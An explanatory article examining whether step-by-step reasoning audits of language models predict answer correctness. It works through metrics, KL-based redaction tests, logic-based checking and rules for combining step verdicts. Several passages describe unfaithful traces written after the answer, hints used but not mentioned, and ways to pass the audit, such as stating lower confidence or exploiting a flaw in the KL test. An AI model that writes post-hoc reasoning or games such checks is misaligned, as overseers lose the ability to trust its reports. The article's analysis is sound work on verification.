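# Does a check for unsupported reasoning steps predict whether an AI model's answer is correct?

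## What a reasoning audit checks and what it is hoped to show

A reasoning audit checks the written reasoning of a large language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Many of these models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. The audit divides that text into steps and checks whether the evidence cited for each step justifies it. It then passes the whole text if every step has support and flags it otherwise.

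Audits are attractive because users often have no independent way to check a model's answer. Someone who asks about a long contract, for example, can compare a cited clause with the claim it is meant to justify, but has no list of right answers to consult. People hope that answers that pass an audit are safer to use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) calls passing its audit "strongly predictive of correctness" on a reading test. The value of such a claim depends on several properties that are easy to confuse.

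### One question, four steps

Suppose a model receives a short local history (invented here) and the question "For how many years did drivers pay a toll on the Harwick Bridge?" The history contains four relevant passages:

- Passage A: The bridge opened in 1931.
- Passage B: In 1954 the council voted to abolish the toll.
- Passage C: Collection stopped two years after the vote.
- Passage D: Drivers paid a toll from the day the bridge opened.

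The model writes four steps and then answers "25 years":

1. The bridge opened in 1931 (passage A).
2. The council voted to abolish the toll in 1954 (passage B).
3. Collection stopped two years after the vote, in 1956 (passage C and step 2).
4. Drivers paid from opening day, so they paid from 1931 to 1956, which is 25 years (passage D and steps 1 and 3).

The four steps make up the trace. An attempt is one run of the model on the question, including its trace and answer, and a second run may go differently. A verifier, usually another language model and sometimes a program, checks whether the evidence each step cites is enough to support it. The answer key is the researchers' list of reference answers, which gives 25 for this question.

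A step has support if the passages it cites, or the earlier steps it relies on, justify its claim. A step is true if its claim matches the world. In practice, an answer is counted as correct if it matches the answer key. The trace is faithful to the computation if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In the attempt above, the steps have support and are true, and the answer is correct, but the text doesn't show whether the trace is faithful. With small changes to the example, some of these four properties would hold while others failed.

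| Change to the example | All steps have support | All steps true | Answer correct | Faithful to the computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The history misprints the opening year, which was really 1932 | Yes | No | No | Open |
| Step 2 cites passage D instead of passage B | No | Yes | Yes | Open |
| The trace has 1930 for the opening and 1953 for the vote | No | No | Yes | Open |
| The steps are unchanged, but the final answer is "23 years" | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
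| The model had 25 from its training data and wrote the steps to fit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model misread 1954 as 1945, calculated from there and answered "16 years" | No | No | No | Yes |

An audit cannot detect an error in the source document, because the verifier checks the reasoning step only against that document. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can correctly cite a document that contains false information.

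*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) contains a real example of a misplaced citation. Asked how much it rained in April, ChatGPT correctly subtracted 0.35 inches from March's 0.81, but cited only the statement that contains the 0.35. A strict audit should flag that step as unsupported, but the flag would be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

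Reasoning errors that don't make the answer wrong are common enough to matter. In an example from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), a model reached the right number of face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day". *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) had people label each step of reasoning about supplied documents, and 49.5% of the traces with at least one unsupported step still ended in the correct answer. That test set was built from traces on which automatic judges disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases, not ordinary use. In the same data, some traces with every step supported ended in wrong answers.

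A model can reason correctly and still state the wrong final answer. Karim and colleagues asked a model to count the r's in "strawberry" by listing the letters and keeping a running count. The count stayed accurate throughout, but on longer traces the model gave a final answer of 6 or 8. An audit should flag this error, but only if it treats the final answer as a step, since the running count doesn't support that answer.

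### Support and faithfulness to the computation

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean two different things, as Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) observe in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*. Some mean that a step is consistent with the question and the earlier steps, which is close to support, while others mean that it accurately describes the model's internal process. Pham and colleagues call these "context faithfulness" and "process faithfulness", and stress that a step can have either one without the other.

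A model's answer and citation may look identical whether or not it used the cited document. If a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document containing that sentence, it may have used the document, or it may have produced the answer from training and attached a citation that fits. Wallat and colleagues call the latter post-rationalization. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) demonstrate it in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. Their model named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they copied four words of the model's sentence into an unrelated plot summary of a Batman television episode and ran the question again, the answer stayed the same but the citation moved to the plot summary. With a small open model, the citation moved in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets and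 about 3% on a set drawn from the web. The test measures where the citation goes, so it provides only indirect evidence of where the answer came from.

A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that altering a step the model depends on should alter the answer in a predictable way. In the bridge example, changing the vote to 1960 in step 2 should produce 31 years. If the model still answers 25, it probably didn't use the trace to reach its answer. Similarly, *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful when information from the question reaches the answer only through the trace. The evidence on whether models reason this way is mixed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites several studies in which models used a hint without mentioning it, and others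 suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to solve the problem.

An audit for support does not include any of these tests. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write a valid-looking trace after reaching its answer and still pass the audit.

### The measures, on ten attempts

Researchers compare audit verdicts with an answer key over many attempts to find out whether the verdicts predict correct answers. The ten attempts below are invented, and each is at a different question. Each attempt's reasoning trace has a score from 0 to 1 for how well evidence supports its steps, and the audit passes a trace that scores 0.50 or more.

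| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Verdict | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Answer | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
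| Pass rate | Share of all traces that pass, whatever their answers | 5 of 10, or 50% |
| Answer accuracy | Share of all answers that match the key | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Precision | Answer accuracy among passed traces | 4 of 5, or 80% |
| Lift | Precision minus answer accuracy among flagged traces | 80% − 40% = 40 points |
| True-pass rate | Share of correct answers whose traces pass | 4 of 6, or 67% |
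| False-pass rate | Share of wrong answers whose traces pass | 1 of 4, or 25% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random correct attempt outscores a random wrong one | 17 of 24 pairs, or 0.71 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the share of pairs, each made of one correct and one wrong attempt, in which the correct attempt has the higher score. Six correct and four wrong attempts make 24 pairs, and the correct attempt scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

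AUROC depends only on the ranking, while most of the other measures change with the pass mark. Raising the mark to 0.90 leaves only attempts 1 and 2 passing, which increases precision to 100% and lift to 50 points but lowers the pass rate to 20%. Accuracy stays at 60% because the model's answers are unchanged, and AUROC stays at 0.71. *VeriCoT* (2025), which checks traces with formal logic, reports pass rate, precision and task accuracy separately, and its results show a similar pattern. On a set of logic problems, the full system passed 45.2% of traces with 94.1% precision, while a reduced variant passed 3.3% with 100% precision. Task accuracy was 75.8% in both cases. Comparing the two on precision alone would favour the reduced variant, even though it passes very few traces.

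Errors in the answer key carry over into all of these measures except the pass rate. If the key is wrong, a sound trace that reaches the right answer counts as a false pass. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found 16 reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

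### Where step checking came from

Step checking began largely as a way to train models on mathematics. Uesato and colleagues compared outcome supervision, which gives feedback on the final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on the steps. On grade-school word problems, the two methods had similar error rates when a majority vote over many samples picked the answer, 23.5% for outcome supervision and 22.3% for process supervision. But among problems with correct answers, human annotators found faulty steps in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces and 11.4% of the process-trained model's, although the annotators disagreed a good deal.

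Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder mathematics and collected 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained a model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. Four steps at 0.95 each, for example, give a score of about 0.81. Choosing the highest-scoring of many candidate solutions solved 78.2% of the test problems, more than choosing with a model trained on final answers.

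Both projects tested whether steps were correct. Ling and colleagues came closer to testing support: they required each step to list the statements it relied on, and showed the verifier only those statements when it checked the step. On a balanced set, where chance is 50%, GPT-3.5-turbo judged 52% of whole traces correctly, and 69% when it checked them step by step in this format. Ling and colleagues also reported that every wrong answer they examined followed from at least one mistaken step. But discarding the traces that failed the check slightly lowered final accuracy, partly because some of them had correct answers.

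The models in these studies are several generations old, but the pattern behind wrong answers has lasted. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 traces from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 79 of the physics questions, with corrected keys. All 83 traces with wrong answers contained an error. Of the 154 with correct answers, 24 contained an error and 130 did not. An audit that reproduced those labels perfectly would have a precision of 100%. Of the 107 traces it flagged, 22% would have correct answers, so the lift would be 78 points, but real verifiers fall well short of that.

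There is a logical reason for the pattern. If the evidence is true, each step follows from it, and the last step answers the question asked, then the answer must be right, so a wrong answer means at least one of these conditions has failed. But a support audit mainly tests whether the steps follow. It doesn't check whether the evidence is true, and it can miss a misread question. Ling and colleagues' checker, for example, missed a trace that treated "pennies" as a unit of money when the question meant coins. An answer can also still be right when a step is unsupported. Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because its justification was incomplete, so a strict support audit could flag some of their 130 clean traces.

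### Three questions that get confused

People who ask whether an audit "works" may have any of three questions in mind.

A reasoning audit is hoped to predict whether a particular answer is right. Testing this requires audit verdicts on individual attempts, matched with graded answers. *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2025) assembled about 38,300 graded cases from six models to study a version of this question, with five responses to each problem. Its baseline was a count of how many responses agreed on the answer. A test needs a baseline like this because an audit that predicts no better than a simpler signal adds little. Easy problems also tend to produce both tidy reasoning traces and right answers, so a fair test also compares correct and wrong attempts at the same problem.

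**Does a higher pass rate mean a more accurate system?** Answering this requires comparing several systems on the same questions under the same audit. Even if passing the audit predicts correctness for individual attempts, the system with the higher pass rate may be less accurate. Suppose a second model tries the ten questions above. Eight of its traces pass, four of them with correct answers, and both flagged traces have wrong answers. Its lift is 50 points, compared with 40 for the first model, and its pass rate is 80%, compared with 50%, but its accuracy is 40%, compared with 60%.

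To show that better-supported reasoning causes more correct answers, an experiment has to repair the unsupported steps, keep the question and model the same, and test whether more answers are correct. Prediction alone is not enough, because a hard question can cause both the unsupported step and the wrong answer. The result also depends on whether the trace is faithful to the computation that produced the answer. A trace written after the answer was reached may still predict whether the answer is correct, but repairing it will not change an answer that never depended on it.

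## Building the audit: splitting, citing, checking and combining steps

Two audits can give the same trace different verdicts even when they use the same verifier model. The verdict also depends on where the designer splits the trace into steps, what evidence the verifier receives, which labels it can give a step, and how the audit turns those labels into a pass or a flag.

### Dividing the trace

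The bridge trace had numbered steps, but models often write long, unnumbered text. Most researchers start a new step at every blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), which has several models look for defects in a trace. *Reasoning Jury* itself starts a new step only when the blank line follows a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so it is less likely to split code or a long piece of algebra. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides traces at punctuation instead.

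*Reasoning Jury* gives two reasons not to use a language model to divide the text by meaning. The model may divide the same trace differently on each run. It may also change the wording as it copies, in which case the audit would check text that the original model didn't write.

Splitting a trace at blank lines is mostly a convention. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defends it on the grounds that Lightman and colleagues used line breaks as boundaries in their large set of human step labels, but acknowledges that researchers have done little to test how best to split a trace.

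Karim and colleagues avoid the problem by asking the model for a structured trace from the start, with one small claim per step. This makes the audit easier to run, but the model may reason differently when it has to use this format.

Step size matters too. Step 4 of the bridge trace contains three claims: drivers paid from opening day, they therefore paid from 1931 to 1956, and this makes 25 years. If the verifier checks these claims as one step, a flag could mean a bad citation or a bad subtraction. Smaller steps show where the problem is, but they also give the verifier more chances to flag something by mistake. Some methods therefore vary step size to follow the structure of the task, as *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes.

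### Choosing the evidence

A strict audit shows the checker only what the step cites. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which checks claims about the behaviour of AI agents, gives its checker only the claim and the exact source material. The checker must decide whether that material fully supports the claim without extrapolation. This catches misplaced citations but also flags steps that rely on something obvious that the model didn't cite.

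A looser audit shows the verifier the whole problem and every earlier step. The verifier can then find support that the model did not cite, but it also has more irrelevant text to read. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on mathematics. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o classified 68.5% of steps correctly when given the full trace and 79.8% when given only the earlier steps that each step needed.

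The gain came from catching more errors. But on traces with correct answers to harder competition problems, the share of steps that GPT-4o classified correctly fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. Another model, o1-preview, produced the reference labels. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in five, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

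The designer must also decide whether a step may rely on common knowledge. Step 3 of the bridge trace needs the fact that 1954 plus two is 1956, which no passage states. *VeriCoT* accepts common-sense premises but writes them out so readers can inspect them. Kohli and colleagues accept as support only the question or case description and what the trace builds on it, so their audit may flag a true statement that any expert would accept.

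### Checking a step by removing its evidence

Karim and colleagues test whether the cited evidence affects the verifier. Each step contains a claim, the identifiers of the passages it cites and, optionally, the model's confidence in the claim. For example, step 2 of the bridge trace might contain the claim that the council voted to abolish the toll in 1954, a citation to passage B and a confidence of 0.90.

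A separate verifier gives the step one of four labels:

- **Entailed:** the evidence establishes the claim.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence conflicts with the claim.
- **Not in context:** the supplied text doesn't contain the claim.
- **Unverifiable:** the verifier can't settle the claim.

Another component then works out the answer from the verified steps alone.

The audit also measures support numerically. The verifier estimates the probability that the text entails the claim, first with the full text and then with the contents of the cited passages replaced by the word "REDACTED". The passage labels and layout stay the same, so that any change in the probability comes from the missing evidence. The probability after redaction is the baseline.

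To compare these probabilities, the audit uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For a claim that either holds or doesn't, the divergence of probability *a* from baseline *b* is:

KL(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

The result is in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. The audit calculates it twice:

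- Required information = KL(stated confidence ‖ baseline)
- Observed information = KL(verifier's probability with the evidence ‖ baseline)

It flags the step if the observed information is less than the required information.

Suppose the stated confidence is 0.90, the baseline is 0.05 and the verifier's probability with the evidence is 0.60. The required information is 0.90 ln(18) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.95), or 2.38 nats. (Karim and colleagues print 2.25 nats for this confidence and baseline, but their formula gives 2.38.) The observed information is 0.60 ln(12) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.95), or 1.14 nats. The audit flags the step because the evidence raised the verifier's probability from 0.05 to 0.60, which is not enough to justify a confidence of 0.90.

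**The test usually reduces to comparing two probabilities.** If the stated confidence and the verifier's probability are both above the baseline *b*, the step passes exactly when the verifier's probability is at least as high as the stated confidence. This is because, with *b* fixed, the slope of KL(*x* ‖ *b*) as *x* changes is ln[*x*(1 − *b*) / (*b*(1 − *x*))], which is zero at *x* = *b* and positive above it, so above the baseline a higher probability always gives a larger divergence. In the example, comparing 0.60 with 0.90 directly gives the same verdict.

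The published results fit this. In one experiment, Karim and colleagues had a model recall a value after different amounts of filler text, and used a fixed target of 0.75 in place of stated confidence. No traces passed when the verifier's average probability was 0.728, and all passed when it was 0.841. Removing the evidence in several different ways changed the baseline but not the verdicts.

As long as both probabilities are above the baseline, lowering it further can't change the audit's verdict, because a lower baseline raises both the required and the observed information. This weakens Karim and colleagues' argument that the redaction marker makes the audit more cautious because it tends to lower the baseline and so raises the required information.

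**The test can pass a step that the cited evidence contradicts.** KL divergence measures how far the probability moved, but not in which direction. Suppose a novel is set in a world where Lyon is the capital of France, and a step cites the novel for the claim that the capital is Paris. With the passage redacted, the verifier might rely on its training and give the claim a probability of 0.90. With the passage restored, the probability drops to 0.01. If the target is 0.75, the required information is 0.09 nats and the observed information is 2.22 nats, so the step passes.

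To stop badly supported steps from passing, the audit must also require the verifier's probability with the evidence to be at least as high as the target. Requiring only a baseline below the target isn't enough, although Chlon, Karim and Awada (2025) use a condition of that kind in *Predictable Compression Failures* when they call a closely related test conservative. With a target of 0.75, a baseline of 0.50 and a probability of 0.10 with the evidence, the observed information is 0.37 nats and the required information is 0.13, so a badly supported step still passes. At that target, this can happen when the baseline is above about 0.32.

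It was probably rare in the main reading test of Karim and colleagues, where the average baseline with all the evidence removed was below 0.04. It is more likely when the verifier's training covered the subject. An audit that also requires the "entailed" label might still catch such a step.

**The baseline does help catch misplaced citations.** Suppose step 2 of the bridge trace cites passage D instead of passage B. Redacting D leaves B available, so the verifier's probability might be 0.95 with or without D. The observed information is then zero, but a stated confidence of 0.90 requires 0.02 nats, so the audit flags the step. However, it would also flag a correct citation if another passage repeated the fact. Giving the verifier only the cited passages avoids this problem, but then its probability would usually be low for a misplaced citation even without the baseline comparison.

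Using the model's own confidence as the target has another weakness, because a model can pass more easily by reporting lower confidence. The step with a verifier probability of 0.60 failed at a confidence of 0.90 but would pass at 0.55. A fixed target avoids this. The audit also needs a verifier that returns the probabilities of the words it generates, which not every provider offers. *Berry*, an open-source tool published on GitHub by leochlon, includes this kind of audit, and its documentation lists Anthropic's models as unsupported for that reason.

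### Checking a step by translating it into logic

*VeriCoT* uses a formal proof for part of the verifier's work. A language model translates each step into a logical formula. A solver, which is a program that works out whether one formula follows from others, then compares it with the statements that the audit has already accepted. The audit handles each step in this order:

1. If the language model can't translate the step after several attempts, the audit labels it **untranslatable**.
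2. If the accepted statements imply that the step is false, the audit labels it a **contradiction**.
3. If the accepted statements imply the step, it passes.
4. Otherwise, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and the audit discards any that conflict with the accepted statements. If the remaining premises make the step follow, it passes. If they don't, the audit labels it **ungrounded**.

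The *VeriCoT* paper illustrates this with a question about whether Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent, Bob. The source document says that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The trace has four steps:

1. "Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob." The language model finds this premise in the question.
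2. "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023." This doesn't follow from the birth year alone, so the language model adds a common-sense premise: a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.
3. "A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies." The document's rule covers everyone under 21, so this narrower rule follows from it.
4. "Therefore, Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023." This follows from the first three steps, with no new premise.

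It is easy to confuse a contradiction with an ungrounded step. The paper says that the audit would report a contradiction if step 2 were "Charlie is at most 15". But the common-sense premise is only that Charlie is at most 18, which leaves open that he is 15 or younger, so the step would be ungrounded by the paper's own definitions. A contradiction would require another premise that sets a minimum age, such as that a person born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. The trace fails either way, but the label matters to someone repairing it.

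The published algorithm still adds an ungrounded step to the accepted statements. A later step that relies on it can therefore pass, and the audit reports the problem only where it first appears. Ungrounded steps were the most common type of failure in the paper's tests.

A pass proves that the translated steps follow from the premises the language model supplied, but not that the translation matches the original sentences or that the premises are true. If the model had supplied the premise that every child born after 2000 qualifies, the solver would also have confirmed Charlie's eligibility. This is a real risk because the language model is used to find premises that make the step work.

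*VeriCoT* can ask another language model to judge the premises. On tax-law questions, this judge accepted 83.9% of the common-sense premises. The judge can make mistakes too, so a person who relies on the proof still needs to read the premises. An argument labeled "untranslatable" may still be sound but hard to express in the logic that the solver supports.

### Separating a step's own error from an inherited one

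One early mistake can affect everything after it. Suppose step 3 of the bridge trace wrongly gives 1957 as the year toll collection stopped. Step 4 then correctly subtracts 1931 from 1957, but its result of 26 years is wrong because of step 3.

Mukherjee and colleagues separate these cases by linking each step to its premises, which are the earlier steps that it needs. The premises must be enough to check the step, and removing any of them must make the step impossible to check. The audit then runs three tests:

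1. A language model looks for mathematical errors in the step on its own.
2. A language model checks whether the step is consistent with its premises.
3. An ordinary program follows the links and looks for steps that pass the first two tests but rely on a faulty premise.

A step that fails either of the first two tests has a native error, and a step that fails only the third has an accumulation error. In the altered bridge trace, step 3 has the native error and step 4 has the accumulation error.

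The audit depends on correctly identifying the premises of each step. Missing a premise can make a sound step look unsupported, while including an unnecessary one usually does little harm. When Mukherjee and colleagues asked models to list all the premises of a step at once, Llama 3.1 70B found about 97% of them on each of four sets of mathematics problems. Asking about one pair of steps at a time took many more calls (190 for a trace of 20 steps) and led models to include steps that mattered only indirectly.

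The links helped most with inherited (accumulation) errors. On grade-school problems with wrong answers, Llama 3.1 70B identified 12% of these errors when it read the full trace and 58% when it used the links. The share of native errors it identified rose from 61% to 75%, but the share of correct steps it classified correctly fell from 97% to 89%.

If one unsupported step is enough to flag the trace, accumulation errors don't affect the verdict, because each one comes from a native error that has already caused a flag. They matter when the audit counts bad steps, because including them could make a single slip in step 2 of a 20-step trace look like 19 separate failures. They also matter for repair, since correcting step 3 of the bridge trace is more useful than rewriting the subtraction in step 4.

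Kohli and colleagues also link steps, but they look for a complete chain of support. A language model labels the relation between each set of earlier segments and a later one as entailment, implied support, neutral or contradiction. An ordinary program then traces each segment's support backwards. A segment needs only one supporting set, but every member of that set must itself lead back to the question or case description.

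A segment is "supported" if the program finds a complete chain from it to the starting material, "unsupported" if it has some apparent support but no chain reaches that material, and an "orphan" if it has no usable support. The last two labels roughly parallel inherited and native errors, but they identify missing support rather than mistakes. So an orphan may be true, and a segment that follows from a false premise may count as supported.

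This approach is stricter than asking a model to judge each segment. Kohli and colleagues tested both on 305 segments of reasoning about real urology cases, which two physicians had labelled. When four open models judged the segments directly, they accepted at least 95% of the good ones but flagged only 4% to 23% of the problematic ones. When the same models supplied the links, the audit flagged 51% to 64% of the problematic segments but accepted only 52% to 59% of the good ones. Orphans made up 38% to 46% of all segments, perhaps because medical reasoning often relies on background knowledge not stated in the trace.

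### Combining the steps into one verdict

The simplest rule passes a trace only if every step passes. This fits the idea that an argument is no stronger than its weakest step, but it gives longer traces more chances to fail.

Suppose every step in a trace has support, but the verifier wrongly flags 5% of such steps. If its mistakes are independent, a trace with *n* steps passes with probability 0.95^*n*, which is 77% for 5 steps and 36% for 20 steps. The table also shows results for higher false-flag rates.

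| Steps in a sound trace | Passes at 5% false flags per step | Passes at 10% | Passes at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |
| 10 | 60% | 35% | 11% |
| 20 | 36% | 12% | 1% |

The higher rates are realistic. Hassana Labs' *When AI fails, and why* reports that an answer-or-abstain rule based on the same kind of information test dropped 10% to 20% of good claims in later tests. The medical audit by Kohli and colleagues would do much worse if every segment had to pass. Its traces averaged 7.6 segments, and its best version accepted only 59% of good segments, so about 2% of sound traces of that length would pass if the errors were independent.

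A real verifier's mistakes may not be independent. A verifier that is unreliable on a topic may wrongly flag several steps in the same trace and none in others, and a larger share of sound traces would then pass than the table shows. At the extreme, if all its false flags fell in the same 5% of sound traces, the other 95% would pass, whatever their length.

Trace length can therefore make two tasks look different even when the verifier is equally good at both. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one model and one splitting rule on five sets of problems. The average trace had 3.0 steps on science questions and 10.5 on logic puzzles. If a verifier wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, a sound trace of average length would pass 86% of the time on the science questions and 58% on the logic puzzles. Splitting the same traces by a different rule can also change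 their pass rate, because it changes the number of steps.

A pass can be just as informative when few traces pass. Suppose a faulty trace has one unsupported step, which the verifier misses 30% of the time. The trace passes only if the verifier misses that step and doesn't wrongly flag any of the others. This happens 24% of the time with 5 steps and 11% of the time with 20. At either length, a sound trace is about 3.2 times as likely to pass as a faulty one. But when an audit covers traces of many lengths, the ones that pass will tend to be short.

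A designer could reduce false flags by checking each flagged step again and keeping the flag only if the verifier repeats it. If the two checks were independent, the false-flag rate would fall from 5% to 0.25%, and 95% of sound 20-step traces would pass. But the verifier would miss 51% of unsupported steps instead of 30%. Two checks by the same model are also likely to share mistakes, so the reduction in false flags would be smaller.

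Verifiers that give each step a score offer more choices. The table compares four ways of combining scores, using three invented traces.

| Trace | Product | Minimum | Mean | First step below 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.90 | None |
| Four steps at 0.99 and step 3 at 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.85 | Step 3 |
| Twenty steps at 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 | None |

With a pass mark of 0.50, all four rules pass the first trace. The mean also passes the second, because four good steps outweigh the bad one. The mean is therefore a poor choice for an audit meant to find any unsupported step. A model could also raise its mean score by adding trivial steps.

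Using the minimum score flags the second trace and passes the third. It gives the same result as requiring every step to score at least 0.50, so it doesn't remove the effect of length. Real scores vary, and a long trace has more chances to include an unusually low one.

The product flags the third trace even though no step looks weak. This makes sense if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier steps are, as Fadeeva and colleagues define it. The product is then the probability that the whole trace is correct, and 20 small risks add up. But if the verifier gives 0.95 to steps that are almost always right, the product penalises long traces for no good reason.

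A first-error rule stops at the first step that fails. It gives the same pass or flag as the minimum, but it also reports the error's location and skips the remaining checks. This can save many checks on long traces, since the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of steps, as *VeryTrace* (2026) notes of its own verifier. However, the location is less reliable than the verdict. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* points to two benchmarks on which even strong verifiers have trouble finding the earliest error. Stopping early also leaves later steps unchecked, and some of them may not depend on the faulty one.

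Premise links can also limit the effect of trace length. The audit can follow them back from the final answer and check only the steps that the answer relies on. If a 20-step trace has 8 such steps, a verifier that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps would pass a sound trace 66% of the time instead of 36%. However, if a link is missing, the audit could skip a step that matters and miss an error in it.

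## Reading the pass rate: what it says about accuracy and what it cannot

When 65% of traces pass an audit, the share of correct answers can be higher or lower than 65%, because the audit flags some traces that end in correct answers and passes some that end in wrong ones, and these mistakes rarely cancel out. Calculating accuracy from the pass rate requires knowing how often the audit makes each kind of mistake, and both rates vary by system and task.

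### The two-by-two table

Each trace passes or gets a flag, and each answer is correct or wrong, so every attempt falls into one of four groups. Write *A* for answer accuracy, *s* for the true-pass rate and *f* for the false-pass rate. The groups then have these shares of all attempts:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | *s*·*A* | *f*·(1 − *A*) | *P* |
| Flag | (1 − *s*)·*A* | (1 − *f*)·(1 − *A*) | 1 − *P* |
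| Total | *A* | 1 − *A* | 1 |

The pass rate *P* is the sum of the first row:

*P* = *s*·*A* + *f*·(1 − *A*)

In the ten invented attempts from the first section, accuracy was 60%, the true-pass rate was 67% and the false-pass rate was 25%. The formula gives 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50, which matches the pass rate of 50%.

Precision is the correct part of the first row divided by the whole row, or *s*·*A*/*P*. Odds make it easier to see what precision depends on. The odds of a correct answer are the number of correct answers for each wrong one, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4. Dividing the two cells of the first row gives:

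odds among passed traces = (*s*/*f*) × odds among all traces

The ratio *s*/*f*, called the likelihood ratio of a pass, is how many times as likely a trace is to pass when its answer is correct as when its answer is wrong. With a likelihood ratio of 5, precision is 83% for a system that is right half the time and 95% for one that is right 80% of the time. With a likelihood ratio of 1, a pass gives no information about whether the answer is correct, so precision equals accuracy. If a coin toss decided whether each trace passed, precision would be 95% on a system with 95% accuracy.

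The likelihood ratio for a flag is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*). The further this ratio falls below 1, the more a flag should lower confidence in the answer.

### Completing a published table

*VeriCoT*, which audits steps by translating them into logic, reports results on three sets of questions. ProofWriter contains logic puzzles in which a short list of facts and rules determines every answer. BioASQ contains biomedical questions with research abstracts as evidence, and the SARA part of LegalBench covers tax law.

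The published results do not include accuracy among flagged traces, but it can be calculated from the pass rate, precision and overall accuracy. On ProofWriter, 42.5% of all traces passed and had correct answers. Since 75.8% of all traces had correct answers, 33.3% of all traces were flagged but had correct answers. Flagged traces made up 54.8% of the total, so their accuracy was 33.3/54.8, or 60.8%.

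| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | LegalBench-SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate (published) | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Precision (published) | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Answer accuracy (published) | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
| Passed and correct (published) | 42.5% | 21.3% | 13.2% |
| Passed and wrong (derived) | 2.7% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Flagged and correct (derived) | 33.3% | 60.1% | 66.8% |
| Flagged and wrong (derived) | 21.5% | 14.6% | 18.0% |
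| Accuracy among flagged traces (derived) | 60.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |
| Lift (derived) | 33.3 points | 3.8 points | 8.2 points |
| True-pass rate (derived) | 56.1% | 26.2% | 16.5% |
| False-pass rate (derived) | 11.2% | 21.5% | 10.0% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass (derived) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The derived figures inherit the rounding of the published ones, so the last digit may be slightly off.

The paper calls the audit "a strong predictor of final answer correctness", mainly because precision was higher than accuracy on all three sets. This is a weak test. Accuracy is an average of precision and accuracy among flagged traces, weighted by the share of traces in each group, so:

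precision − *A* = (1 − *P*) × lift

Precision therefore exceeds accuracy whenever lift is above zero, however small it is.

The phrase is fair for ProofWriter, where a correct answer was five times as likely to pass as a wrong one and the audit flagged about nine in ten of the wrong answers. The test questions had only two possible answers, so the 60.8% accuracy among flagged traces was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

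The BioASQ figures don't support using the check to select correct answers. Answers that passed were correct 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% of all answers and 80.5% of flagged ones. In every 100 answers, someone who used only those that passed would avoid about 15 wrong answers but discard about 60 correct ones. The lift on tax law was a little better but still modest, at 8.2 points.

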